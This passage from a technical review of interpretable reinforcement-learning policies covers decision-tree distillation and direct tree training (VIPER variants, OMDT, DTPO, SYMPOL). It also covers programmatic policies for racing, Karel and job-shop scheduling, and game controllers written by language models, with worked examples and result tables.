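Copying gets harder when several agents act together. The obvious approach, which Milani and colleagues call IVIPER, runs VIPER once for each agent while the original networks control all the others. Each tree therefore learns to work with highly competent partners. If trees then control every agent, one agent may wait for a move that its partner never makes.

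MAVIPER collects its data with all the trees acting together and grows the trees jointly, one level at a time. Before it adds a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each recorded state. It drops a state from the data if too few of the agents would act correctly there, because one agent's correct action helps little when its partners act incorrectly. Its weights also average over the actions that other agents might take, whereas IVIPER assumes they all act like their networks.

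Milani and colleagues tested both methods in three small simulated worlds, with trees at most six levels deep. When one agent switched to a depth-six MAVIPER tree and its partners kept their networks, the team retained more than 75% of its original performance in every world. The difference between the methods was clearest when a whole team switched. In one world, two defenders must cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which target is real. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders had a success rate 0.44 higher than IVIPER's.

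The trees also suggest why. In MAVIPER's trees, each defender mostly tested features of a different target. Both of IVIPER's defenders mostly tested features of the real target, so they tended to leave the decoy uncovered and reveal which target was real. Diagnosing this from two neural networks would take far more work.

Growing the trees jointly is slow, however. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which returns to fitting each tree separately but draws the whole team's data from one shared pool, weighted by the team's average Q-values, so that all the trees focus on the same critical states. It also saves simulation time by collecting more episodes late in training, when the trees behave more like the final ones. On coordination tasks and simulated traffic lights, HYDRAVIPER matched the best earlier methods in a fraction of the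 running time.

### Copying from a fixed dataset

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that can label new states in every round. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, drop this requirement. Their method, EXPLAIN, collects episodes from the teacher once and fits a linear policy to them, similar in form to the three-line policy for Mountain Car. It adjusts the student to increase

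expected A(s, a) − η × (squared difference between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities)

where the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is what action a gains or loses compared with the teacher's usual behaviour. The advantage term prices each action separately, so a near-equivalent action costs almost nothing even in a state where some other action would be a disaster. VIPER's weight can't make that distinction. The second term is ordinary imitation, and η sets its strength.

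Dispoto and colleagues derive the two terms from a very loose bound on the lost return. The bound multiplies the squared difference between the policies by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. The experiments on simple control tasks use an η of 0.01 or 0.001. The theory therefore motivates the method but guarantees little about any particular student.

In a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them designed to have the same effect, adding the advantage term gave a higher average return and less variation than imitation alone. In Mountain Car with 50 levels of force, where small errors matter little, imitation alone was enough.

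An ordinary log of what doctors did would not be enough for EXPLAIN, because its dataset must contain the teacher's Q-value for every available action, or something equivalent. The states in the dataset also all come from the teacher's own episodes, which caused the trouble in the racing game.

In a financial trading example, the teacher was a large set of boosted trees, with importance spread over most of its inputs. The linear student reduced to one rule: buy when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and bet on a fall when it is smaller. The rule made money in a simulation without transaction costs.

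### What a copy explains

Dispoto and colleagues say the agent learned this rule. Their evidence is that the student earns a satisfactory profit compared with the teacher's, but a different rule could earn a similar profit. Whether this matters depends on whether the teacher or the student does the trading.

A tree that replaces the network becomes the policy, so only its return matters. Milani and colleagues note that others class VIPER as a post hoc method, but they themselves use it to make policies for deployment, and they judge the trees by performance instead of similarity to the network. For this purpose, the right choice in the worked example is the tree that agrees with its teacher only half the time.

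If the network still chooses the actions, the tree's explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, so the same tree misdescribes half the network's decisions. VIPER's resampling makes such errors more likely in states with low weights. A safety inspector might accept this, since the tree is more likely to be right where mistakes are serious. Publishing the state weights with the tree would partly answer Rudin's objection that users can't tell which explanations are wrong.

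Describing a network and replacing it also require different data. A tree that only describes the network never acts, so it can't drift into states the network wouldn't visit. It only needs data from the states the network does visit, which behaviour cloning collects. Cloning without resampling is therefore probably the better way to describe a network in normal operation, even though it is a poor way to replace one. DAgger's extra states become useful if the reader wants to know what the network would do in unusual states.

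Rudin's point that a copy can rely on different features would apply even if the tree agreed perfectly with the network. The Atari Pong tree's inputs did not include the opponent's paddle, which appeared in the screen images given to the network. If the network's moves depended on that paddle, no tree built on those inputs could have shown it, however closely the tree matched those moves.

In the simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that the tree could make its paddle swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault, so an engineer who treated the tree as a description of the network would have looked for a bug that didn't exist. Bastani and colleagues corrected the tree, which made it safer to deploy but did not fix any undiscovered faults in the network.

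## Training a decision-tree policy directly

Copying a network works only if the network's strategy suits a small tree. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, built a driving game where copying fails. The agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road and earns one point per unit. It earns 10% less in lane 1, while lanes 2 and 3 have potholes that each subtract 5 points. A large tree can store the positions of the potholes, switch lanes to avoid them and score close to 50. A tree with a single leaf has to stay in one lane. It would score 45 in lane 1, but in lane 2 it would hit about 17 potholes and finish at roughly −33. A network that scores close to 50 rarely uses lane 1, so a one-leaf tree that copies it would pick lane 2 or 3.

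Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found the same problem in a frozen-lake task, a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes. They gave VIPER an optimal teacher and limited its trees to three levels of tests. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1, VIPER's trees averaged 0.19, while directly optimised trees of the same size averaged 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER's tree had leaves for that side, although the tree's own moves never led there. This left too few leaves to steer around the holes on the left.

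Policy-gradient methods, which engineers use to train neural networks, are hard to apply to a decision tree's yes-or-no tests. These methods calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of the action taken, then adjust the parameters to favour actions that turned out well. In a yes-or-no test, a small change almost always has no effect. Take the Mountain Car test "is the velocity below 0?" and a car moving at 0.02. Raising the threshold changes nothing until it passes 0.02, when the action flips. The slope of the action's probability with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The choice of feature is even harder to train this way, because there is nothing halfway between testing velocity and testing position.

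### Soft trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes or no with a probability:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the probability rises from 0 to 1 around it. A state takes one branch with probability μ and the other with probability 1 − μ. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree outputs the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf. This output is differentiable with respect to every parameter, so an ordinary policy-gradient method such as PPO can train the whole tree.

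Silva and colleagues also considered Q-learning, which would train the leaves to predict Q-values. In a four-state example where the correct threshold is 2.5, the Q-learning updates were zero at five thresholds, so training could settle on a wrong one. The policy-gradient updates were zero at only one threshold, about 2.465.

The soft tree is hard to read because each test combines all the features and each decision combines all the leaves. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training. They keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test, replace the test's probability with a yes or no, and give each leaf its most likely action.

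Hardening a soft tree can reverse its decision. Suppose a state has a 0.55 chance of reaching leaf A, where a right push has probability 0.6, and a 0.45 chance of reaching leaf B, where a right push has probability 0.1. The soft tree pushes right with probability 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375, so it usually pushes left. Hardening rounds both the 0.55 and the 0.6 up to 1, so the tree always pushes right. If a left push earns 10 points and a right push earns nothing, the expected reward falls from 6.25 to 0.

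Dropping features to turn a soft tree into a hard one does further damage. Marton and colleagues show a soft tree for cart-pole whose first test gives the cart's position a weight of −1.14 and the pole's angle a weight of 0.94. The hard tree can keep only one of these features, so it loses a weight similar in size to the one it keeps.

| Experiment | Task | Soft tree | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
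| Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 |
| Silva and colleagues | Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Marton and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 128 |
| Marton and colleagues | Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 |

The two cart-pole results differ greatly, perhaps partly because Silva and colleagues report the best agents from a search over tree sizes, while Marton and colleagues average five training runs. Silva and colleagues did not compare their trees with VIPER. In Marton and colleagues' tests, VIPER's five-level trees scored far higher than the hardened soft trees in cart-pole, averaging 457, and slightly higher in Lunar Lander, averaging −200. Vos and Verwer tried hardened soft trees on their own set of problems but left them out of the analysis because they did no better than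 random policies.

### Paying for each question

Topin and colleagues work around a decision tree's lack of gradients by changing the decision problem the agent is trained on. In their iterative bounding MDP, the agent starts each decision knowing only the full range of each feature. It can take an ordinary action, or it can compare one feature with a value, which incurs a small penalty and narrows that feature's range. After an ordinary action, every range resets to its full width.

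In Mountain Car, the agent would start with only the ranges of possible values, −1.2 to 0.6 for position and −0.07 to 0.07 for velocity. It might accept a penalty to test whether the velocity is above 0, find that it lies between 0 and 0.07, and push right. Every decision starts from the same full ranges, so a deterministic policy always runs the same first test, which is the root of a tree. To write the tree down, a program feeds the full ranges to the trained network and records the test it selects. The program then feeds in the ranges that would follow from each result, and continues until every branch ends in an ordinary action.

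However large the network is, the extracted tree matches its policy exactly. The penalty discourages unnecessary questions. An engineer can limit the tree's depth by blocking further questions after a set number.

Topin and colleagues compared this method with VIPER in three small tasks. In cart-pole, both could reach the maximum score of 200 with two-level trees. In a crafting game where some items require others, both reached the best possible return of −4, but trees from the new method's best version averaged 3.9 levels, while VIPER's averaged 5.7 or 6.0, depending on its teacher. In the pothole game, the same version scored 49.2 and VIPER scored 46.3. When they fixed the tree depth in advance, the new method consistently scored higher in that game because it could fall back on lane 1.

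The weakness is that the policy observes only the ranges, so it can't always distinguish different states. This makes the problem partially observable, and *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) analyses it as such. The paper shows that the problem is easier when the original task is plain classification, because it can then be put in a fully observable form. Topin and colleagues give the critic access to the full state during training, but the policy still has to act without it. Marton and colleagues consider the altered problem harder than the original and say that this limits the method to very simple tasks. There is a hint of this even in the pothole game, where the PPO version learned little more than to stay in lane 1, averaging 45.4 with trees about one level deep.

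### The best tree of a given size

If the engineer knows every state, transition probability and reward, finding the best small tree becomes an optimisation problem with a provable answer. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), takes this information and a maximum depth. Its main variable, x(s, a), counts how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The program maximises

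Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to a balance in every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a)

The left side counts departures from state s. The right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals from all other states and actions. So far this is a textbook way to find the best policy of any size. OMDT adds binary variables that select one feature and threshold for each test and one action for each leaf. A final constraint sets x(s, a) to zero unless state s ends in a leaf that holds action a.

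This is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return reaches that limit, the tree is provably optimal. If time runs out first, the engineer still gets a tree and knows at most how much better another of that size could be.

Vos and Verwer gave the solver two hours on each of 13 problems, using trees with three levels of tests. The solver proved its tree optimal in seven of them. OMDT's average return was higher than VIPER's in eight problems, equal in three and lower in two. VIPER again had exactly optimal teachers, so poor teachers can't explain its lower returns.

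The teacher's complexity doesn't explain all the gaps between OMDT and VIPER either. In a problem called xor, the right action depends on two features in combination, so no single test is much use. OMDT found a perfect three-level tree, so a tree of that size could have copied the teacher completely, yet VIPER scored 0.34. This is probably because CART, which fits VIPER's trees, picks one test at a time and never revisits its choices. Some of OMDT's advantage therefore comes from a better search for trees, which would probably help with copying a teacher too.

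OMDT scales poorly to larger problems. It took two seconds on a 4-by-4 frozen lake with 16 states. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states, which produce 218,175 constraints, and after two hours OMDT's tree scored 0.43, compared with 0.80 for VIPER. Most practical tasks have far more states, and many have no known table of transition probabilities.

### Policy gradients on hard trees

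Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, drop the need for such a table. Their algorithm, DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), needs only a simulator. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, with the help of a critic network.
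3. For each recorded state, calculate how the action probabilities should change to raise the return.
4. Fit a new tree to the changed probabilities, using the version of CART that predicts numbers.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective.

The training algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the tree's output, where the objective is differentiable, and CART then searches for tests that produce the target output. Suppose pushing left and pushing right each have probability 0.5 in some state, the agent pushes right, and the advantage is 1. With a step size of 1, the target probability of pushing right rises to about 0.73. If the targets for other states in the same leaf favor pushing left, CART averages the targets unless it finds a test that separates the states.

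Every tenth round, DTPO also tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most likely action, and it outputs the best of these copies at the end. Making the leaves deterministic can still lower the return, but the tests account for this before DTPO chooses the final tree. DTPO's main weakness is that it builds a new tree from scratch each round, so the latest batch has to contain all the information the tree needs. Like other policy-gradient methods, it can also get stuck with a policy that no small change improves.

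Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER in 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves per tree and three training runs each. VIPER had the higher average return in ten and DTPO in seven. VIPER's teachers were deep Q-networks, which learn Q-values. Seven of the environments show where the differences came from:

| Environment | VIPER | VIPER's teacher | DTPO | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 306 | 494 | 493 |
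| Pendulum | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Much of the difference in these results comes from the two underlying learning methods rather than from the trees. VIPER failed at 3D navigation because its teacher did. In the OMDT experiments, it had solved a harsher version of the same game with an exact teacher. On the largest frozen lake, PPO learned almost nothing, and DTPO, which is based on PPO, also did poorly. Tic-tac-toe gives the clearest evidence for training the tree directly, because VIPER had an excellent teacher there and still did worse than the directly trained tree.

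On the 12-by-12 frozen lake, VIPER nearly matched its teacher when allowed up to 16 leaves instead of eight, which also weakens the example at the start of this section. The case for training a tree without a teacher is strongest when the tree has to be very small.

DTPO's trees can be quite easy to read. In a harder version of cart-pole, the pole starts hanging down and the agent must also keep the cart near the centre of the screen. A 29-node DTPO tree for this task first tests whether the cart is far to the left, far to the right or in between. The branches for the two sides mostly drive the cart back to the centre, and they are mirror images of each other, although nothing in the training required that.

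SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, keeps one tree throughout training and adjusts its tests. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every feature and uses the feature with the highest score. The test computes a value from a smooth curve, and the tree always rounds this value to yes or no before acting. Training skips the rounding when it calculates slopes. For example, for a velocity of 0.02 and a threshold of 0, the curve gives about 0.505, which the tree rounds to yes. Training uses the curve's slope at that point, about 0.25, to move the threshold.

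These slopes are only approximations, and a small change to the first test can send most states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore uses larger batches of data for each update as training goes on. Without this increase, its average score across five control tasks dropped from 0.99 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes in the control tasks. They scored 500 in cart-pole, against 480 for VIPER trees with up to eight levels, and −57 in Lunar Lander, against −169. VIPER was slightly ahead in Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, at −75 against −80. In five small grid worlds, SYMPOL was clearly better in two and the methods were close in the other three. All the Lunar Lander trees did poorly compared with the network, which scored 241. VIPER did far better in Lunar Lander in the *DiPRL* tests, so such comparisons depend heavily on the set-up.

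Marton and colleagues also found that plain DAgger-style copying did about as well as VIPER in trees this small, so VIPER's weighting of critical states made little difference. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this result.

The DistShift grid world shows why it helps to be able to read the tree. The agent has to get around lava to reach a goal that is always in the top right corner. SYMPOL solved it, but the tree's rules amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, so Marton and colleagues could see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural networks. They then retrained the tree with random positions, and the new tree contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

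### A one-test policy for steel bridges

Hardening a soft tree reduces its performance less if its tests are almost hard by the end of training. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, divide the weighted sum in each test by a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.01. A sum of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55 at the start, as in the earlier example, and practically 1 at the end. In their first trial, on a classification problem, hardening cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.1% when the temperature was fixed at 1. With a falling temperature, accuracy stayed at about 91.8%. Starting at 0.01 did not work well because the slopes were too unstable to learn from.

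They then trained a policy for maintaining steel girder bridges. The state is the share of girders in each of four conditions, from best (s₁) to worst (s₄). Each year the agent can do nothing, maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace, at assumed costs of 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,000 units per girder element. The worse the condition, the greater the chance of a failure costing 100,000. The aim is to minimise the total discounted cost over 200 years.

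The soft tree had 9,216 adjustable numbers. During training, a penalty pushed unhelpful weights towards zero. Moayyedi and Yang then hardened the tree and removed tests with negligible weights, branches that no state could reach, and tests whose two leaves held the same action. One decision node and two leaves remained:

```
Is 5.72·s₁ − 0.663·s₂ − 3.88 at most 0?
├─ yes → repair
└─ no  → maintenance
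```

This is an oblique tree, but it almost reduces to a test of one feature, s₁, the share of girders in the best condition. The policy switches to repair when s₁ falls to about 0.68 if none of the girders are in the second-best condition, or to about 0.71 if all the remaining girders are. It therefore repairs the bridge in any year when less than about 70% of the girders are in the best condition, and otherwise does maintenance.

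Readers can also use the formula to check its accompanying description. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best. In their data on 222 Oregon bridges, the average shares are 63.5% and 33.3%, respectively. The formula gives 3.63 − 0.22 − 3.88 = −0.47 for a bridge with those shares, so it gets a repair even though the best condition is more common.

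| Policy | Average cost per girder element |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,541 |
| Soft tree | 1,577 |
| Pruned tree | 1,594 |

These averages come from 1,000 simulated bridges per policy. The pruned tree costs 3.5% more than the network. In a second set of 1,000 simulations, the pruned tree averaged 1,591. Two readable policies from conventional methods did worse, at 1,759 for one based on estimated reliability and 2,133 for one that uses only the most common condition. Moayyedi and Yang did not test VIPER.

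The policy always chooses some action but never rehabilitates or replaces a bridge, probably because of the assumed prices and effects of each repair. Moayyedi and Yang warn that bridge owners would have to vet those assumptions before using the policy. They also show that an agency can add its own rule. Requiring rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561. Costs vary by about 700 between simulated bridges, so a difference of 30 could be chance unless both policies were tested on the same bridges.

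## Policies written as programs, formulas, logical rules and state machines

The pruned bridge tree picks one of two fixed actions based on the bridge's current condition, and some sensible maintenance rules don't fit that form. Spending in proportion to the rate of decay requires arithmetic, which a decision tree can approximate with many leaves. Repairing every third year requires memory, so a tree can't express that rule unless someone adds a counter to its inputs. Keeping a bridge open while its only detour is closed depends on a relation between two bridges, so a tree would need a separate test for every pair of bridges.

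Other readable forms can express such rules directly. Milani and colleagues list algebraic expressions, logic, and fuzzy controllers (whose conditions can hold to a degree) as ways around the limits of trees, but warn that some take more effort to learn to read. A designer must also choose each form's vocabulary in advance, and the search can't find a policy that this vocabulary can't express.

### A program that drives a racing car

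Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested programs as policies in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. In plainer notation, one of the acceleration programs they found is:

```
if −0.001 < position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                          target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 · (target − rpm now)
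             +  0.01 · (sum of target − rpm over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 · (previous rpm − rpm now)
```

Here "position" is the car's distance from the centre line of the track and "rpm" is the engine speed, both rescaled. The formula is a PID controller, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity at a target. Its three terms depend on the current gap between the quantity and its target, the accumulated gap, and the gap's rate of change.

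Suppose the engine speed is steady at 0.40. The target off the centre line is also 0.40, so the output there is 0. On the centre line the target is 0.44, and the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.161. If the engine speed has climbed to 0.40 in steps of 0.01, the last term contributes −0.488 and the total on the centre line falls to −0.326. The program therefore stops accelerating before the engine reaches its target. A tree with a fixed number in each leaf could only approximate this smooth response in steps.

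A reader can also see that the branch in the program's first line probably has little effect. Positions run from −1 to 1, so the central band covers 0.1% of the range, and a moving car will rarely be in it. This fits the result of one experiment on the easier of two tracks, where programs without branches were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, though they were six seconds slower on the harder track.

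The general language that Verma and colleagues defined allows far too many programs to search. They narrow it with a sketch, a grammar that fixes the outline of the program and leaves blanks. The sketch for TORCS permits PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them, and the search fills in the conditions and coefficients:

1. Train a neural network to drive, and record a lap.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch and imitate the network's actions. Drive with each of them and start from the one with the highest reward.
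3. Let the current program drive a lap, and label the situations it reaches with the network's actions.
4. List programs with a similar structure, fit their coefficients, and keep the one whose outputs are closest to the network's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is the idea behind DAgger. The network serves only as a guide, because closeness to its actions is an easier target for the search than the reward of a whole lap. Removing one part at a time showed how much the method depends on each:

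| Driver | Lap on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without branches | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without step 3 | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without the sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

Without the sketch, the search never found a program that could finish a lap. Much of the knowledge in the final policy therefore came from an engineer who already knew that PID control suits cars.

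### Was it the program or the slow driving?

The programs were slower than the network but handled sensor failures and new tracks better. When the engine-speed and position sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. The programs also finished all four tracks not used in training, and the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues concluded that, with a well-designed sketch, such policies are robust and transfer easily to new environments.

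Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward for the network can be written as

V · (β · cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

where V is the speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight along the track, going faster raises the reward only while |d| is less than β. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues cut it to 0.5, so that speed becomes a liability at half the distance from the centre.

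The more cautious networks took 1:17 on the easier training track, slower than the program. About three-quarters of them finished one unseen track and about 70% finished the other. All the networks that had learned Aalborg finished both of its test tracks. These shares count only the networks that learned to complete their training track, which were 13 of 30 on the easier track and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. The result removes most of the evidence that programs generalise better because they are programs, but the networks are still unreliable to train and hard to interpret.

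### Moving the teacher towards the program

A program that copies a fixed network has the same problem as a copied tree, since the network's way of driving may not suit any short program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, let the two adapt to each other. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps:

- **Neural step.** Keep the program π fixed and train a network f to correct it, so that the car acts on π(s) + λ·f(s). The small constant λ keeps the combined driver close to the program.
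- **Projection.** Fit a new program that imitates the combined driver, again with DAgger-style relabelling.

The network supplies the gradients that a program lacks, and each new teacher differs only moderately from a program the language can express. Verma and colleagues prove that errors from imperfect projections do not build up over the rounds, though the proof assumes the cost is a convex function of the policy.

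They trained 25 drivers of each kind per track. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of drivers that crashed:

| Driver | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 313, 0% | 244, 0% | 403, 0% |
| Neural network | 79, 24% | 101, 40% | crash, 92% |
| Program copied from the network (2018 method) | 108, 24% | 163, 40% | crash, 92% |
| VIPER tree | 84, 24% | 111, 40% | crash, 92% |
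| PROPEL program | 94, 4% | 147, 12% | 257, 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78, 4% | 110, 16% | 236, 36% |

The copies crash exactly as often as the network they imitate. PROPEL does much better, but it starts from a simple hand-written controller that never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it too failed on several tracks. The comparison therefore shows the value of a safe starting point at least as much as the value of alternating.

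The same method can produce trees, which were faster than the programs on all five tracks. The programs crashed less on the hardest tracks and transferred better, but they finished in only 10 of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, compared with 2 of 20 for the networks. A pairing counts as finished if at least half the drivers completed a lap.

### Loops, and searches without a teacher

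The racing programs restart at every time step, so they don't use loops that last from one step to the next. Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves and handles markers, comes with a language that has such loops. Suppose the robot stands in an open field and senses only whether the cell ahead is clear. A program can make it move three cells, turn left, and repeat this four times, which traces a square. A decision tree with the same input would choose the same action every time, because the input never changes.

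LEAPS, a 2021 method that Rajabpour and colleagues re-examine, searches for Karel programs without copying a neural policy. It generates random programs from the grammar and trains a network to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar lists. It then searches over these lists for a program with a high return.

LEAPS programs scored a perfect 1.00 in stair-climbing and maze tasks, both on small grids and on 100 by 100 grids. A network that saw the whole grid fell from 1.00 on small grids to 0 on large ones. In a harvesting task, LEAPS also fell, from 0.45 to 0. Rajabpour and colleagues then trained a simpler network with the same kind of sparse input as the programs, plus its own previous action. It scored 1.00 on large grids in four of the five tasks and 0.04 in harvesting.

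The designer's choice of inputs seems to explain most of the original gap. The input "Is the square ahead clear?" means the same thing on a grid of any size, whereas a picture of the whole grid doesn't. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that fairer tests of programs would use tasks that need a stack or a queue, which are hard for networks to learn.

### A program for a factory floor

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply a search without a teacher to job shop scheduling. Each job is a sequence of operations on particular machines, each machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "take the operation with the shortest processing time". The policy in their system, ProRL, chooses which of five such rules to apply at each moment. One of its programs is:

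```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the operation with the shortest processing time
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the balance of machine load, remaining job time and shortest remaining operation time, respectively.

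If all five values are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. Raising ST to 0.7 lowers that sum to −0.133 and makes the second sum 0.307, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left. If JD then rises to 0.9, both sums are negative and the shortest operation goes first. A planner can follow each switch but would struggle to explain why ST has a weight of −1.84.

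A ProRL program is an oblique decision tree with dispatching rules in its leaves. ProRL changes the tree's structure at random, uses trial runs to fit each variant's weights, and keeps the best variant. Hu and colleagues limit the depth to four because people struggle to understand larger programs.

The results below show how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on problems with the given numbers of jobs and machines:

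| Method | 15 × 15 | 50 × 15 | 100 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single dispatching rule for each problem | 17.7% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| Neural network that picks among the rules | 17.0% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| ProRL | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| SI GD, a network that builds schedules directly | 9.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| CP-SAT, a conventional solver, in one hour | 0.02% | 0.00% | 3.9% |

ProRL clearly beats a network given the same choices, perhaps partly because the reward arrives only when the schedule is complete. This makes it hard for the network to learn value estimates, while ProRL needs only each program's final score. However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for every problem and scored it on the same problem. A factory with new orders each morning would have to repeat the search every day. The full search takes about 22 minutes, and a shortened version that still beat the network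 takes less than a minute.

ProRL's vocabulary is limited to five dispatching rules and five measurements of the factory, and it can't discover new ones. The ProRL paper leaves the automatic discovery of both to future work. In return, a production planner can understand every part of the program and edit it ("Proving properties of a readable policy and repairing it by hand").

### Programs that language models write

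Large language models can write a policy in an ordinary programming language, which removes the need for a special grammar. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) applied the idea to Atari games and reported results competitive with deep reinforcement learning after much less play. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The language model writes a Python policy, an automatic check catches code that won't run, several agents play with the policy, and the model revises it using feedback. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a pool of earlier programs for multiplayer games and builds on the three highest-rated.

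Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Code to Control*. They give the language model a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and velocities, the available actions, and a general statement of the goal. The model gets no demonstration or description of how the game works. It writes a controller, then revises the code after receiving the record of each episode, for up to 20 episodes.

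One revision in Pong changed two lines:

| | Where the paddle should go | When it holds still |
|---|---|---|
| Before | ball's height | within 8 pixels of the target |
| After | ball's height + 5 × its vertical velocity | within 4 pixels of the target |

Suppose the ball is at height 100 and moves 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 106. The old controller doesn't move the paddle because it is within 8 pixels of its target. The new one aims for 115, which is 9 pixels away, so it starts moving the paddle before the ball arrives. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode, out of a maximum of 21. By then the model had written seven versions and used 25,312 steps of play. A PPO network scored higher, but after 20 million steps.

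Across six Atari games, the controllers beat PPO's 20-million-step results in three and did worse in the other three. The scores come from the best single episode of each run, so a lucky game can inflate them. The language model was probably also trained on a good deal of text about Pong and Space Invaders, and the count of 25,312 steps doesn't account for that training.

Revision often makes a controller worse. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier version in the same run, and 28% scored more than 25% below the previous episode. None of the programs crashed or returned an invalid action. Scores usually fell because the model replaced good control logic with worse logic, so Ahmed and colleagues always keep a copy of the best version, which typically appeared around the fifth episode.

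In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the three best controllers survived stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps without any changes to their code. In several other cases, refitting the numbers in the code restored full survival. When gravity was reversed, no choice of numbers worked because the controller needed a different structure.

Writing the whole policy as code seems to be harder when the policy must anticipate an opponent. *AutoHarness* (2026) used this approach for 16 one-player text games and reached an average training score of 0.939 after about 89 rounds of revision. It left out two-player games because playing them well often requires searching ahead during the game, and the program would also need a model of the game to do this.

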